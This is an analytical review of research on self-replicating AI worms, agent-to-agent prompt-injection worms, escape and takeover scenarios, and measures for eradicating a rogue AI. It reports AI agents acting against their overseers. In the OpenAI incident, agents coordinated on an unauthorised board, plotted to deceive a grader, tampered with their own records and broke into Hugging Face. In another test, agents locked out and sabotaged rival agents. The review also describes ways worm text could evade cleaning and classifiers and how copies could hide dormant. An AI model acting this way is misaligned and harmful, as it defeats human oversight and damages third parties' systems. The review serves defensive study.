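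It is also doubtful that a worm running on the television boxes could double in three days. A group of 15 boxes produces 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. To double in three days, it would have to capture 15 more boxes using about 6,700 tokens on each. That might be enough if the boxes were identical and the same method worked on all of them, but not if each target took hundreds of calls, as it did for the Toronto worm. A worm on hardware this slow therefore could not both adapt to each device and spread quickly.

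Smaller models are faster but make more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer. It produced about 13 tokens per second, but when asked to switch on a garage light, it issued the command even though the light was not on its list of permitted devices. The test took one evening and used six prompts.

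The 4.3-day limit also assumes that the cleaning rate stays constant. If defenders take three days on average to clean a device, the worm shrinks. If it then becomes harder to find and they take six, it starts growing again and doubles about every 11 days. Devices that nobody ever cleans can keep the worm growing even if it doesn't adapt. If these make up a tenth of all devices and the worm infects devices at random, cleaning the rest instantly would only slow it to doubling every 30 days, until it ran out of such devices.

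### Nobody was defending the networks

The Toronto network had no antivirus software, active firewall or other active defence. Every machine could reach every other, and the researchers had planted at least one flaw in each target. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out features that would make the worm harder to detect or remove. They suggest that surviving copies could retake machines after a clean-up, but nobody cleaned any machines during the runs.

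Palisade's targets also lacked defences that real servers usually have, such as intrusion detection. There is no sign that anyone tried to remove the worm in Anthropic's eight-device test. These experiments therefore provide information about the transmission rate b on easy networks, but almost none about the removal rate, the detection probability, or how either would change if the worm responded to a defender.

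Some critics think even the evidence of spread is weak. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own testing software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the devices required no login. Nolan quotes him as concluding that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

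The instruction to spread matters less than Kurtzer's objection implies, because a criminal who released a worm would give the same instruction. It matters more to the concern that a model might start copying itself without being told to. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts to do so in its evaluations.

The planted flaws are a more serious weakness. Guan and colleagues reply that attackers use the same kinds of flaws against real companies, and Air and colleagues say that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. These are reasonable answers if the question is whether a worm can spread from one vulnerable machine to the next, but the reproduction number also depends on how many machines are vulnerable. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw, the worm would waste most of its time on machines it couldn't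 enter, and defenders would have more time to find it.

Critics can also object that a model's files are large enough for their transfer to be noticed. The files of Palisade's larger Qwen model total about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues answer that companies working with AI routinely move files of this size, and that the model's way of transferring them varied from run to run. This answer is less convincing for homes, where even a compressed model takes up several gigabytes. 量子位 suggests that a network operator would notice a television box moving that much data. Such boxes already download gigabytes of video, so large uploads would be a better warning sign.

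The Toronto worm was easy to recognise and left similar traces in every experiment. Guan and colleagues attribute this to their own restraint and say a future worm could use its reasoning to hide. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Judging by the models of self-disciplined worms, hiding would probably slow the worm somewhat, and it is already slow. It needed five days to reach about 16 machines, while Code Red reached hundreds of thousands within a day. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this gives defenders more time, though they expect the advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, but they had one target at a time and were given its location.

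In the decoy experiments described earlier, by contrast, defenders actively misled an AI attacker, but the attacker did not copy itself. Combining the two designs would be the obvious next step. The defender would need to clean machines during the run and change its methods. The researchers would need to measure whether the worm's growth differed from a prediction based on the cleaning rate and the worm's growth without a defender.

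### Agents that locked one another out

SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes one Anthropic test in which both sides could respond, although it was not designed to test a worm. Researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model for four hours, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to translate a shared program into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies had information about the others.

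Every model tested concluded that the other agents were deliberately obstructing it, and tried to disable or outlast them. Agents disabled each other's accounts and ran programs that repeatedly searched for and stopped their rivals' work. They also planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work, and some of their malware could copy itself. In some runs one agent revoked the others' access and took control, and in others agents gave up.

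Many conflicts ended peacefully. Some agents detected that their instructions contradicted each other, stopped fighting and recorded what they had done, and some asked for a human to intervene. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while older models such as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often won by force or failed to settle the conflict. However, the most capable models often locked out their rivals before negotiating.

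This test shows that language models can recognise an opponent's interference and take countermeasures within hours, without being told to fight, whereas the Conficker worm's operators needed weeks. But the researchers measured how the conflicts ended, not how far anything spread, so a defender can't use the results to estimate how a worm's reproduction number would change under pressure. A truce was possible because all three agents had legitimate tasks and a human they could ask, but a worm released by a criminal might have no reason to accept one.

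The agents fought even though they were copies of the same model. Other research by Anthropic, also described by SecurityWeek, found that agents built on identical models tend to make identical decisions when they receive the same prompt. The agents in the conflict test had different instructions, but copies of a worm would normally share one goal, so a defender shouldn't count on them to fight each other.

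## Spread and coordination among AI agents

Instructions can spread from one AI agent to another without either agent copying itself to a new machine. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a file editor to complete tasks, and it often reads text that other agents have written. If that text leads an agent to follow its instructions and pass them on, the instructions are a replicator, even though the model's weights are not copied. The defender then has to remove the instructions from agents' memories and files.

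### An epidemic projected from success rates

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested text that spreads between agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. An infected agent tries to get a second agent to add the text's instructions to a file the second agent reads at startup. If this works, the second agent follows the instructions and tries to infect the agents it meets. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the language model behind the agents.

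To project what could happen across all 40,000 installations, Zhang and colleagues put these rates into an SIS model. Suppose each agent meets k others per cycle, each meeting leads to infection with probability a, and someone cleans a share γ of the infected agents per cycle. The infected share of the population then settles at

1 − γc/βc

where βc = ln(1 + k·a) and γc = −ln(1 − γ). These correspond to the transmission and removal rates in continuous time, so the formula is the usual 1 − 1/R0.

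With five contacts and 5% of infected agents cleaned per cycle, between 95% and 97% of agents stay infected. With 50% cleaned, the range is 37% to 58%. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the infection dies out once the cleaning rate γ exceeds k·a/(1 + k·a), which is 67% per cycle for the most resistant model and 81% for the least resistant. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that frequent cleaning can't prevent a large outbreak by itself. It's hard to say how demanding these rates are, because Zhang and colleagues don't specify how long a cycle lasts.

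Only the success rate comes from the experiments, while the number of contacts and the cleaning rate are assumptions. The model also treats all agents as equally likely to meet. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because people might notice the odd requests and some owners will have changed the default settings. The instructions also degrade when agents have to write them out themselves. Chains of infection then averaged 3.0 of a possible 5 steps, compared with 4.8 when agents recommended a ready-made add-on containing the instructions.

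The projection may be too low in one respect, because a trial counted as a success only if the agent both passed the instructions on and carried out the harmful part. An agent can refuse the harmful part and still infect others. With the most resistant model, the infected agent passed the instructions on in 55% of trials, but only 40% of trials counted as successes. Using 55% in the formula raises the projected long-run infected share at 50% cleaning from 37% to 48%.

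### A weaker variant that avoids cleaning

A forecast that holds these parameters of the formula fixed misses the effect of new variants of the text. Suppose a variant succeeds half as often but is much harder to notice, so that the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle falls from 50% to 5%. The numbers for the variant are invented.

| Text | Success rate | Cleaned per cycle | Agents infected in the long run |
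|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 50% | 37% |
| Variant, if cleaning stayed the same | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Variant that avoids most cleaning | 20% | 5% | 93% |

The variant would infect most of the population despite being half as infectious, and it would grow faster than the original at first, by 90% per cycle instead of 50%. A defender who knew only that it was half as infectious would expect it to die out. The variant would be as common as the original even if its cleaning rate fell only from 50% to about 35%.

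Some of the experiments suggest how owners could end up cleaning fewer infected agents. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that agents could run, none of the harmful actions succeeded, but the text still got into the start-up file in 75% of trials and spread onward in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. As with WannaCry's broken variants, owners would see no damage and have little reason to clean up.

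The researchers also tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a similar program that scans add-ons before installing them. The scanner blocked the original versions every time. After the researchers rewrote them, the scanner flagged nothing, and the attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw. People made these changes, as with the botnets whose operators released new versions. The text itself could only make the infected agent try again after a refusal, up to three attempts in all. With one model, even this raised the success rate from 54% to 78%.

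One existing setting stopped the worm in every test. It runs an agent's tools in a sandbox and discards changes to the start-up file when the session ends, so it works even if nobody recognises the worm's text. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read enabled it, although only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments.

### Who infects whom

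AgentWorm's projection treats infected agents as equally infectious. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead recorded who infected whom among simulated office and household assistants. Each assistant has a private memory and can't contact the others, but their users exchange files. An assistant that reads a poisoned file may store the file's instructions in memory and later write them into a new one, which another user's assistant then reads.

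The largest tests ran 30 assistants for up to 60 time steps, starting with three poisoned files. The researchers ran three of these simulations with each of four language models, and between 60% and 100% of the assistants became infected. Total infections rose roughly in a straight line, as they did for the Toronto worm. In these tests, the reason was that infections could spread only as fast as users exchanged files.

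The spread was very uneven. Of the assistants infected by step 30, which had about 20 steps left to infect others, 43% infected none. The 20% that infected the most others caused 62% of the infections. The three largest spreaders were the assistants with the most widely read files, so screening widely read files could prevent much of the spread with little effort. But a replicator that planned its route might avoid those files.

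Assistants infected in the first 15 steps went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the language model. For those infected in steps 16 to 30, the average was 0.4 to 0.9. These estimates are rough, since each early average is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. The highest, 2.1, includes one assistant that infected 19 others, and would be about 1.4 without it.

R fell because uninfected assistants were running out, as in the SIR model. Nobody was removing the instructions from infected assistants, which kept them in memory with no measurable loss over 15 steps. A defender who had introduced a useless countermeasure at step 15 would have seen R drop below 1 and might have credited the countermeasure.

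A quiet period was also poor evidence that the spread had ended. In one run, infections descending from one poisoned file stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants. In another, a file written at step 5 kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. Infections continued because the files were still in circulation, not because any copy had strategically lain dormant. For the same reason, resetting an assistant's memory doesn't protect it for long if it can read another infected file the next day.

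In these tests, the attack relied on a service run by the attacker, and blocking that service would work somewhat like a takedown. Infected assistants sent each new file to the service, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. In a small test without the service, assistants that had the instructions in memory left them out of 32% of new files at the first step of a chain and about 65% at the next two.

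The text did not adapt during the outbreaks, but beforehand an AI agent, with some human guidance, had repeatedly tested and revised the wording for each language model. This took 109 trial runs for the easiest of the four models and 4,002 for the most resistant, GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also tested a classifier that checks what an assistant is about to store in memory. It flagged all 104 infected memories taken from the main attack, but the researchers had developed that attack without the classifier in place. An attacker who could test against the classifier would probably evade it more often.

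### The OpenAI message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) is OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

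OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On 12 May, during training, one agent left a note there asking whether others had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff linked an alert to a security test but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

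The agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the flaws they had used and rebuilt the store, which also erased the board. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new board using a different method.

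This was much faster than the weeks or months that botnet operators took to recover, but it probably wasn't a planned response to the clean-up. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that started the main new board was stuck on its task and wanted help. It didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board a few hours earlier. OpenAI says that the model behind most of the activity had trained while the first board existed, and that training had rewarded some unauthorised communication. Erasing the messages therefore didn't remove the model's tendency to communicate this way, so the model acted as a reservoir, as Emotet's operators had.

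The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. They accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained the codes, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about the grader.

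The agents were planning around a defence they expected to meet. The laboratory tests of AI worms did not examine this ability. But the agents were wrong about the defence, because OpenAI's grader checked only the code. They could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Agents also tried to tamper with records of their own actions, and sometimes succeeded.

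Coordination often broke down. Some agents ignored requests to wait or interfered with each other's work, and one accidentally posted under another's name. On 13 July, some agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

On 11 July, an agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time switched to the attack, and about 700 took part in total. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and some objected on the board.

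### Was it an epidemic?

Participation grew quickly at first, but the pattern doesn't closely match an epidemic curve. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents posting after three hours and 76 after six. If each participant had kept recruiting at the initial rate, there would have been thousands after six hours. Every agent that looks at a shared board can see the messages there, so the number of agents exposed doesn't have to rise with the number already taking part. Later increases also came after OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The counts don't show who recruited whom, so they can't be used to calculate a reproduction number.

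More agents seem to have stayed out of the attack because they never found the board than because they refused to join. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and probably no more than 6% of them found the board. Most of those joined the attack, but the 90% figure may not apply to agents in general, because the ones that found the board were mostly stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat.

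In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent propose an explanation that divides the spread of unsafe strategies among agents into mutation, contagion and recovery. A mutation is an unsafe strategy that an agent devises by itself. Contagion occurs when another agent encounters the strategy and adopts it. An agent recovers if it abandons the strategy or someone stops it.

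Mutations can be rare for each agent and still be likely overall. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board, there is a 95% chance that at least one in 30,000 will (illustration). In the simplest version of the model, what happens next depends on

R0 = d·q

where d is the average number of agents that receive the strategy from one affected agent before it recovers, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts it. Making mutations rarer reduces the number of outbreaks that start, but it doesn't reduce R0.

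Wu and colleagues tested whether agents that rarely start something harmful will continue it. They used a model with weakened safeguards to begin a harmful piece of work in each of 20 scenarios, stopping just before a prohibited action. They gave each beginning to other models as if those models had written it earlier, with the instruction "Continue". For comparison, the same models did ordinary tasks and received the harmful requests directly. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model carried out the prohibited action.

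| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe work to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm occurred in 0–5% of ordinary tasks but in 40–95% of scenarios after exposure. For three of the four models, unfinished work was considerably more effective at eliciting harm than a direct request. This suggests that good behaviour on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how a group of agents will behave once one of them has gone wrong.

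The percentages can't simply be used as q, however. The models received the unsafe work as their own history, whereas agents on a message board read posts from others and can ignore them. The result also depended on how much of the work the models received. DeepSeek-V4-flash did no harm when the history stopped earlier, although it often did nothing useful either. Each model attempted each scenario only once.

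The study does not estimate d or test whether a model that adopted the unsafe work would pass it on. Its results also don't establish how often agents make the first mistake, because a model that took no harmful actions in 20 ordinary tasks could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. When Wu and colleagues checked public testing tools, they found one whose supposedly separate environments could exchange information by default, but they did not observe agents using this route. They acknowledge that they have not reconstructed the OpenAI incident or demonstrated an outbreak that spreads through several agents.

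### Coordination without replication

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that any agent in the Hugging Face incident copied itself or its model's weights to another machine. OpenAI launched the agents, so it determined how many there were. Strategies and software did spread among them, which more closely resembles the experiments with infected text, although nobody in the incident had written the messages to make agents pass them on.

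Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The attack had already weakened considerably when Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Containment would have been harder if the agents had put working copies of themselves on machines outside OpenAI, because ending the original runs would not have stopped those copies.

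Stopping the agents did not remove what they had written. Wijk and colleagues report that a later group found the same board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. Erasing only the board had already failed in early July because the model soon produced another, so OpenAI needed to deal with both the board and the model. It cut off access to the software store, and by 23 July it had reported that all runs of the model family were shut down. Six days later, OpenAI says, it found and shut down one more version that had been receiving little traffic.

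## Expert estimates and scenarios of eradication

Nobody has yet had to eradicate a replicator that plans, so estimates of how hard it would be rest partly on judgement. Researchers have considered how an escaped AI might support itself, surveyed experts about worms, imagined escapes in detail and examined the emergency measures a government could take.

### What an escaped AI would need

In July 2023, METR proposed a threat model it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the question was whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. The agents didn't have to steal a model's weights, because they could use a model on a company's servers as ordinary customers do. The company could stop these agents by closing their accounts, but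 that wouldn't stop a copy that has its own weights.

METR's Clymer, Wijk and Barnes returned to the subject in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) cites their work in discussing scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the Internet.

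An AI that rents its computers has to pay for them. Suppose each copy earns E dollars a day, pays C in rent, and needs K dollars to set up another copy. If the copies reinvest everything and the defender shuts down a share g of them each day, the population grows at the rate

(E − C)/K − g

Suppose each copy earns $70 a day (E) and pays $50 a day in rent (C), and setting up a new copy costs $200 (K). The population grows by 10% a day if nobody interferes, and shrinks if the defender shuts down more than a tenth of the copies each day. Identity checks that doubled the set-up cost would halve the growth rate. Growth would stop if the copies competed for the same work and drove their earnings down to $50 a day. A dormant copy still has to pay rent, so $1,000 in savings would last it only 20 days.

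These limits don't apply to a replicator that runs on computers it has broken into. It doesn't need to earn anything, and it can store its weights on someone else's disk for free. How much money a replicator needs therefore depends largely on how good it is at breaking into computers.

The evidence on self-replicating AI has changed quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks lasting weeks. At that point, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks lasting a little over two hours. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The laboratory worms described earlier avoided these checks by breaking into machines, and each copy took hours at most, not weeks. The threat also depends on whether an AI could survive for months while defenders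 tried to remove it, which no experiment has tested.

It is also unclear why an AI would start copying itself without instructions. Air and colleagues think current systems may have no lasting motivation to do so. The podcast host Robert Wiblin points out that companies train models to pursue solutions aggressively, and that METR found agents routinely trying to cheat on its hardest tests. An agent trained this way might copy itself to help with a task, even if it had no goal of surviving afterwards.

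### A survey about people who use worms

The best quantitative estimates are for computer worms that people write with AI's help, not for strategic replicators. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied how much more damage people could do with worms if they had this help. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, in waves of 17 to 21 respondents.

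Halstead and Righetti focus on worms that encrypt or destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think the hardest part of making such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", which is attack code that spreads without any user action, gains high privileges and works against widely used software. Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

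Respondents considered two versions of 2026. In one, AI had stopped improving. In the other, leading AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time, to develop an elite exploit in three months. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

The median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high in the second version. Median expected damage for the year was two to five times as high and reached tens of billions of dollars.

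Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either of two policies would reduce the risk: keeping models closed, with safeguards, or giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. But estimates of how much these policies would help varied a lot, and several respondents doubted that four months was enough. Conficker supports their doubts, because it infected millions of machines after a patch was available.

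The tripling is a rough estimate. Even if the 20 respondents were a random sample of experts, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest. The respondents had also read an earlier version of the GovAI study, so their agreement with it on the size of the risk isn't independent confirmation.

The median expert expected AI to provide this much help to hackers in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates are probably too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is far better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey. They did not consider the threshold met when they wrote, since Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards.

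These figures don't measure how hard a worm would be to eradicate or what an AI acting alone would do. WannaCry did its damage even though defenders halted it within hours, and its broken variants survived for years but did little harm.

### Four imagined escapes

Several writers have described in detail how an escaped AI might behave. The four scenarios in the table make very different assumptions.

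| Scenario | Hiding | Coordination | Defenders | Computing power and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Nobody notices the escape | Escaped copies work with copies still at the developer | Don't know there is anything to remove | The developer's own computers keep improving the AI |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | The developer announces the escape | The AI acts as a single negotiator | The US government organises a response in about a week | The AI uses scams and threats, and may demand more computers |
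| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | Largely undetected at first | Hijacked devices jointly train a stronger version | Try to lock down the Internet, but mostly stop law-abiding companies | A cryptocurrency scheme, then a billion hijacked devices |
| *AI and Leviathan* | People know about the AIs | Several weak AIs spread separately | Have years to prepare, and take control of computing and networks | Stronger AI needs far more computing power than the escaped AIs have |

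In the first scenario, secrecy decides the outcome. The AI develops biological weapons, provokes a conflict between the United States and China, and releases pathogens in 30 cities before anyone tries to remove it. In the second, speed matters most because the AI calls the president within days of escaping.

The third scenario requires a billion ordinary devices to work together well enough to train a much more capable AI. The experiment with television boxes described earlier suggests that this would be very slow on weak hardware, although many of the hijacked devices in the story would be faster than those boxes. The fourth scenario instead assumes that escaped AIs can't improve quickly. They cause enough trouble to split up the Internet, but they are only one of several forces changing the world.

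These scenarios are stories whose writers could choose whatever assumptions the plot required, so they can't establish how likely any outcome is. They do illustrate how much eradication depends on whether an escaped AI can keep improving, a possibility that the worm models in earlier sections leave out. Defenders facing an AI that can't improve can learn from early failures and use the same method again. If the AI can keep improving, estimates of the probability of detecting it may be out of date before the defenders finish their first search.

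### Whether governments could shut it down

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for stopping a dangerous AI by switching it off. Defenders have to identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

The first condition could fail early. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. RAND wrote this delay into the exercise, so it isn't an estimate of how long identification would take. But a population of copies that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold during a week's delay.

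Vermeer, also at RAND, examined the other two conditions for an AI that has already spread around the world. The analysis covers three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A replicator that plans could keep copies outside that area, and covering all land would take about 1,500 explosions at the same rate. Many devices would still survive, since a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

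The second measure is to shut down the Internet, and Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- The large networks that carry most traffic could stop announcing routes to one another. The US government would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably based abroad.
- The servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses could go offline. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. However, stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
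- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

All three would slow the AI's spread or make it harder for copies to coordinate, but none would remove copies from machines. People would have to organise that removal without the Internet.

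Vermeer's third measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter would have a large advantage if it could use whole data centres while its target had to steal computing power from scattered devices. But restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

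Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so prevention is especially important. This pessimism depends heavily on the analysis starting with an AI that is already worldwide or about to be, can function without human maintenance and threatens humanity. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be cheaper and more precise if defenders acted before the AI had spread.

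### Containing copies that wait

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, pays more attention to this earlier stage. The paper uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period when a capable AI that has just escaped may still depend on a few identifiable computers and networks. In a later case, a swarm of agents has spread across cloud servers and household devices. The swarm is difficult to eradicate even though no single agent is very sophisticated.

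Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment from neutralisation. Containment cuts off the data centres, networks, electricity and other resources that the AI needs to operate freely, though some copies may survive. Neutralisation removes the remaining threat. It must come before defenders restore services, or the AI could start again from nearly the same position. In one example, an AI stores pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the emergency appears to be over.

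Every day without networks or electricity does enormous harm to people, while the AI's stored files stay intact unless someone wipes or replaces the devices. An AI that plans ahead would therefore expect the defenders to give up first, so the threat of a long shutdown might not make it act any sooner. Gruetzemacher suggests preparing food supplies, medicine and power systems for such an emergency. These preparations would let the defenders sustain a shutdown for longer and might deter an AI from trying to take control.

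Defenders could also leave parts of the network off permanently or replace the infrastructure. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacement would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but that governments probably wouldn't choose it unless the damage were already close to existential.

The order of measures matters too. Vermeer would use hunting programs first and then restrict the Internet, whereas Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first and then hunt it. Containing the AI first stops its growth sooner, but hunting programs need a network to reach infected machines. Defenders would probably have to keep some connections open, which the AI might also use.

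Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on RAND's work, so any agreement between them is not fully independent. Neither tested any of the proposed measures.

### The dispute over eradication

Some researchers believe a sufficiently capable replicator could not be eradicated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. Air and colleagues describe a growing population of agents that nobody owns and that has "no single off switch".

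The lack of a single off switch makes eradication laborious, but not necessarily impossible. Smallpox had none either, yet vaccination campaigns eradicated it. The case that eradication is impossible is stronger if copies can remain dormant and undetected on machines that defenders can't reach, and if a few surviving copies are enough to restart the spread. Smallpox could not lie dormant in people this way.

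The chance of eradication depends heavily on how many surviving devices the AI needs to restart. Suppose 10,000 devices each hold a complete copy of an AI, and a clean-up has a one in a thousand chance of missing each device, independently of the others. On average, ten devices remain. If any one of them can restart the AI, the chance that the clean-up has succeeded is about one in 22,000. If the AI needs 15 such devices to run at all, as in the television-box experiment, the chance that too few remain is about 92%. Even then, the AI could recover if a simpler program captured more devices.

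The opposing view is that a replicator would stay contained because it would need scarce hardware and money, and its opponents would have more of both. The hardware argument is strongest for the most capable models, which need equipment that relatively few organisations own. A smaller model can run in more places but is likely to plan less well. For now, an AI may be unable to be both very capable and very hard to find, though this limit will matter less as small models improve.

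Controls on payments are less dependable. After North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, they laundered $160 million within 48 hours. An AI would have no state protecting it, but it would need much less money, and none for computers it stole.

Superior resources would help defenders fight running copies, because those copies use electricity, processors and networks, but would help less with finding a copy stored as an inactive file. A replicator's need for hardware and money is therefore better evidence that defenders could keep its population small than that they could find every copy. Both sides could be right if a small population survived for years without being able to grow.

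Such a population would matter less if it couldn't do serious damage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper's optimistic view that practical safeguards can be designed for critical infrastructure, even against a superintelligence. Such safeguards would let defenders tolerate a few survivors, much as health agencies tolerate diseases they can control but not eradicate.

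If the replicator used an open-weight model, people could still download the model after defenders had deleted every escaped copy. Someone could give it the same instructions and release it again, as outsiders did with altered copies of WannaCry. Defenders would therefore need to remain able to detect and remove new outbreaks.
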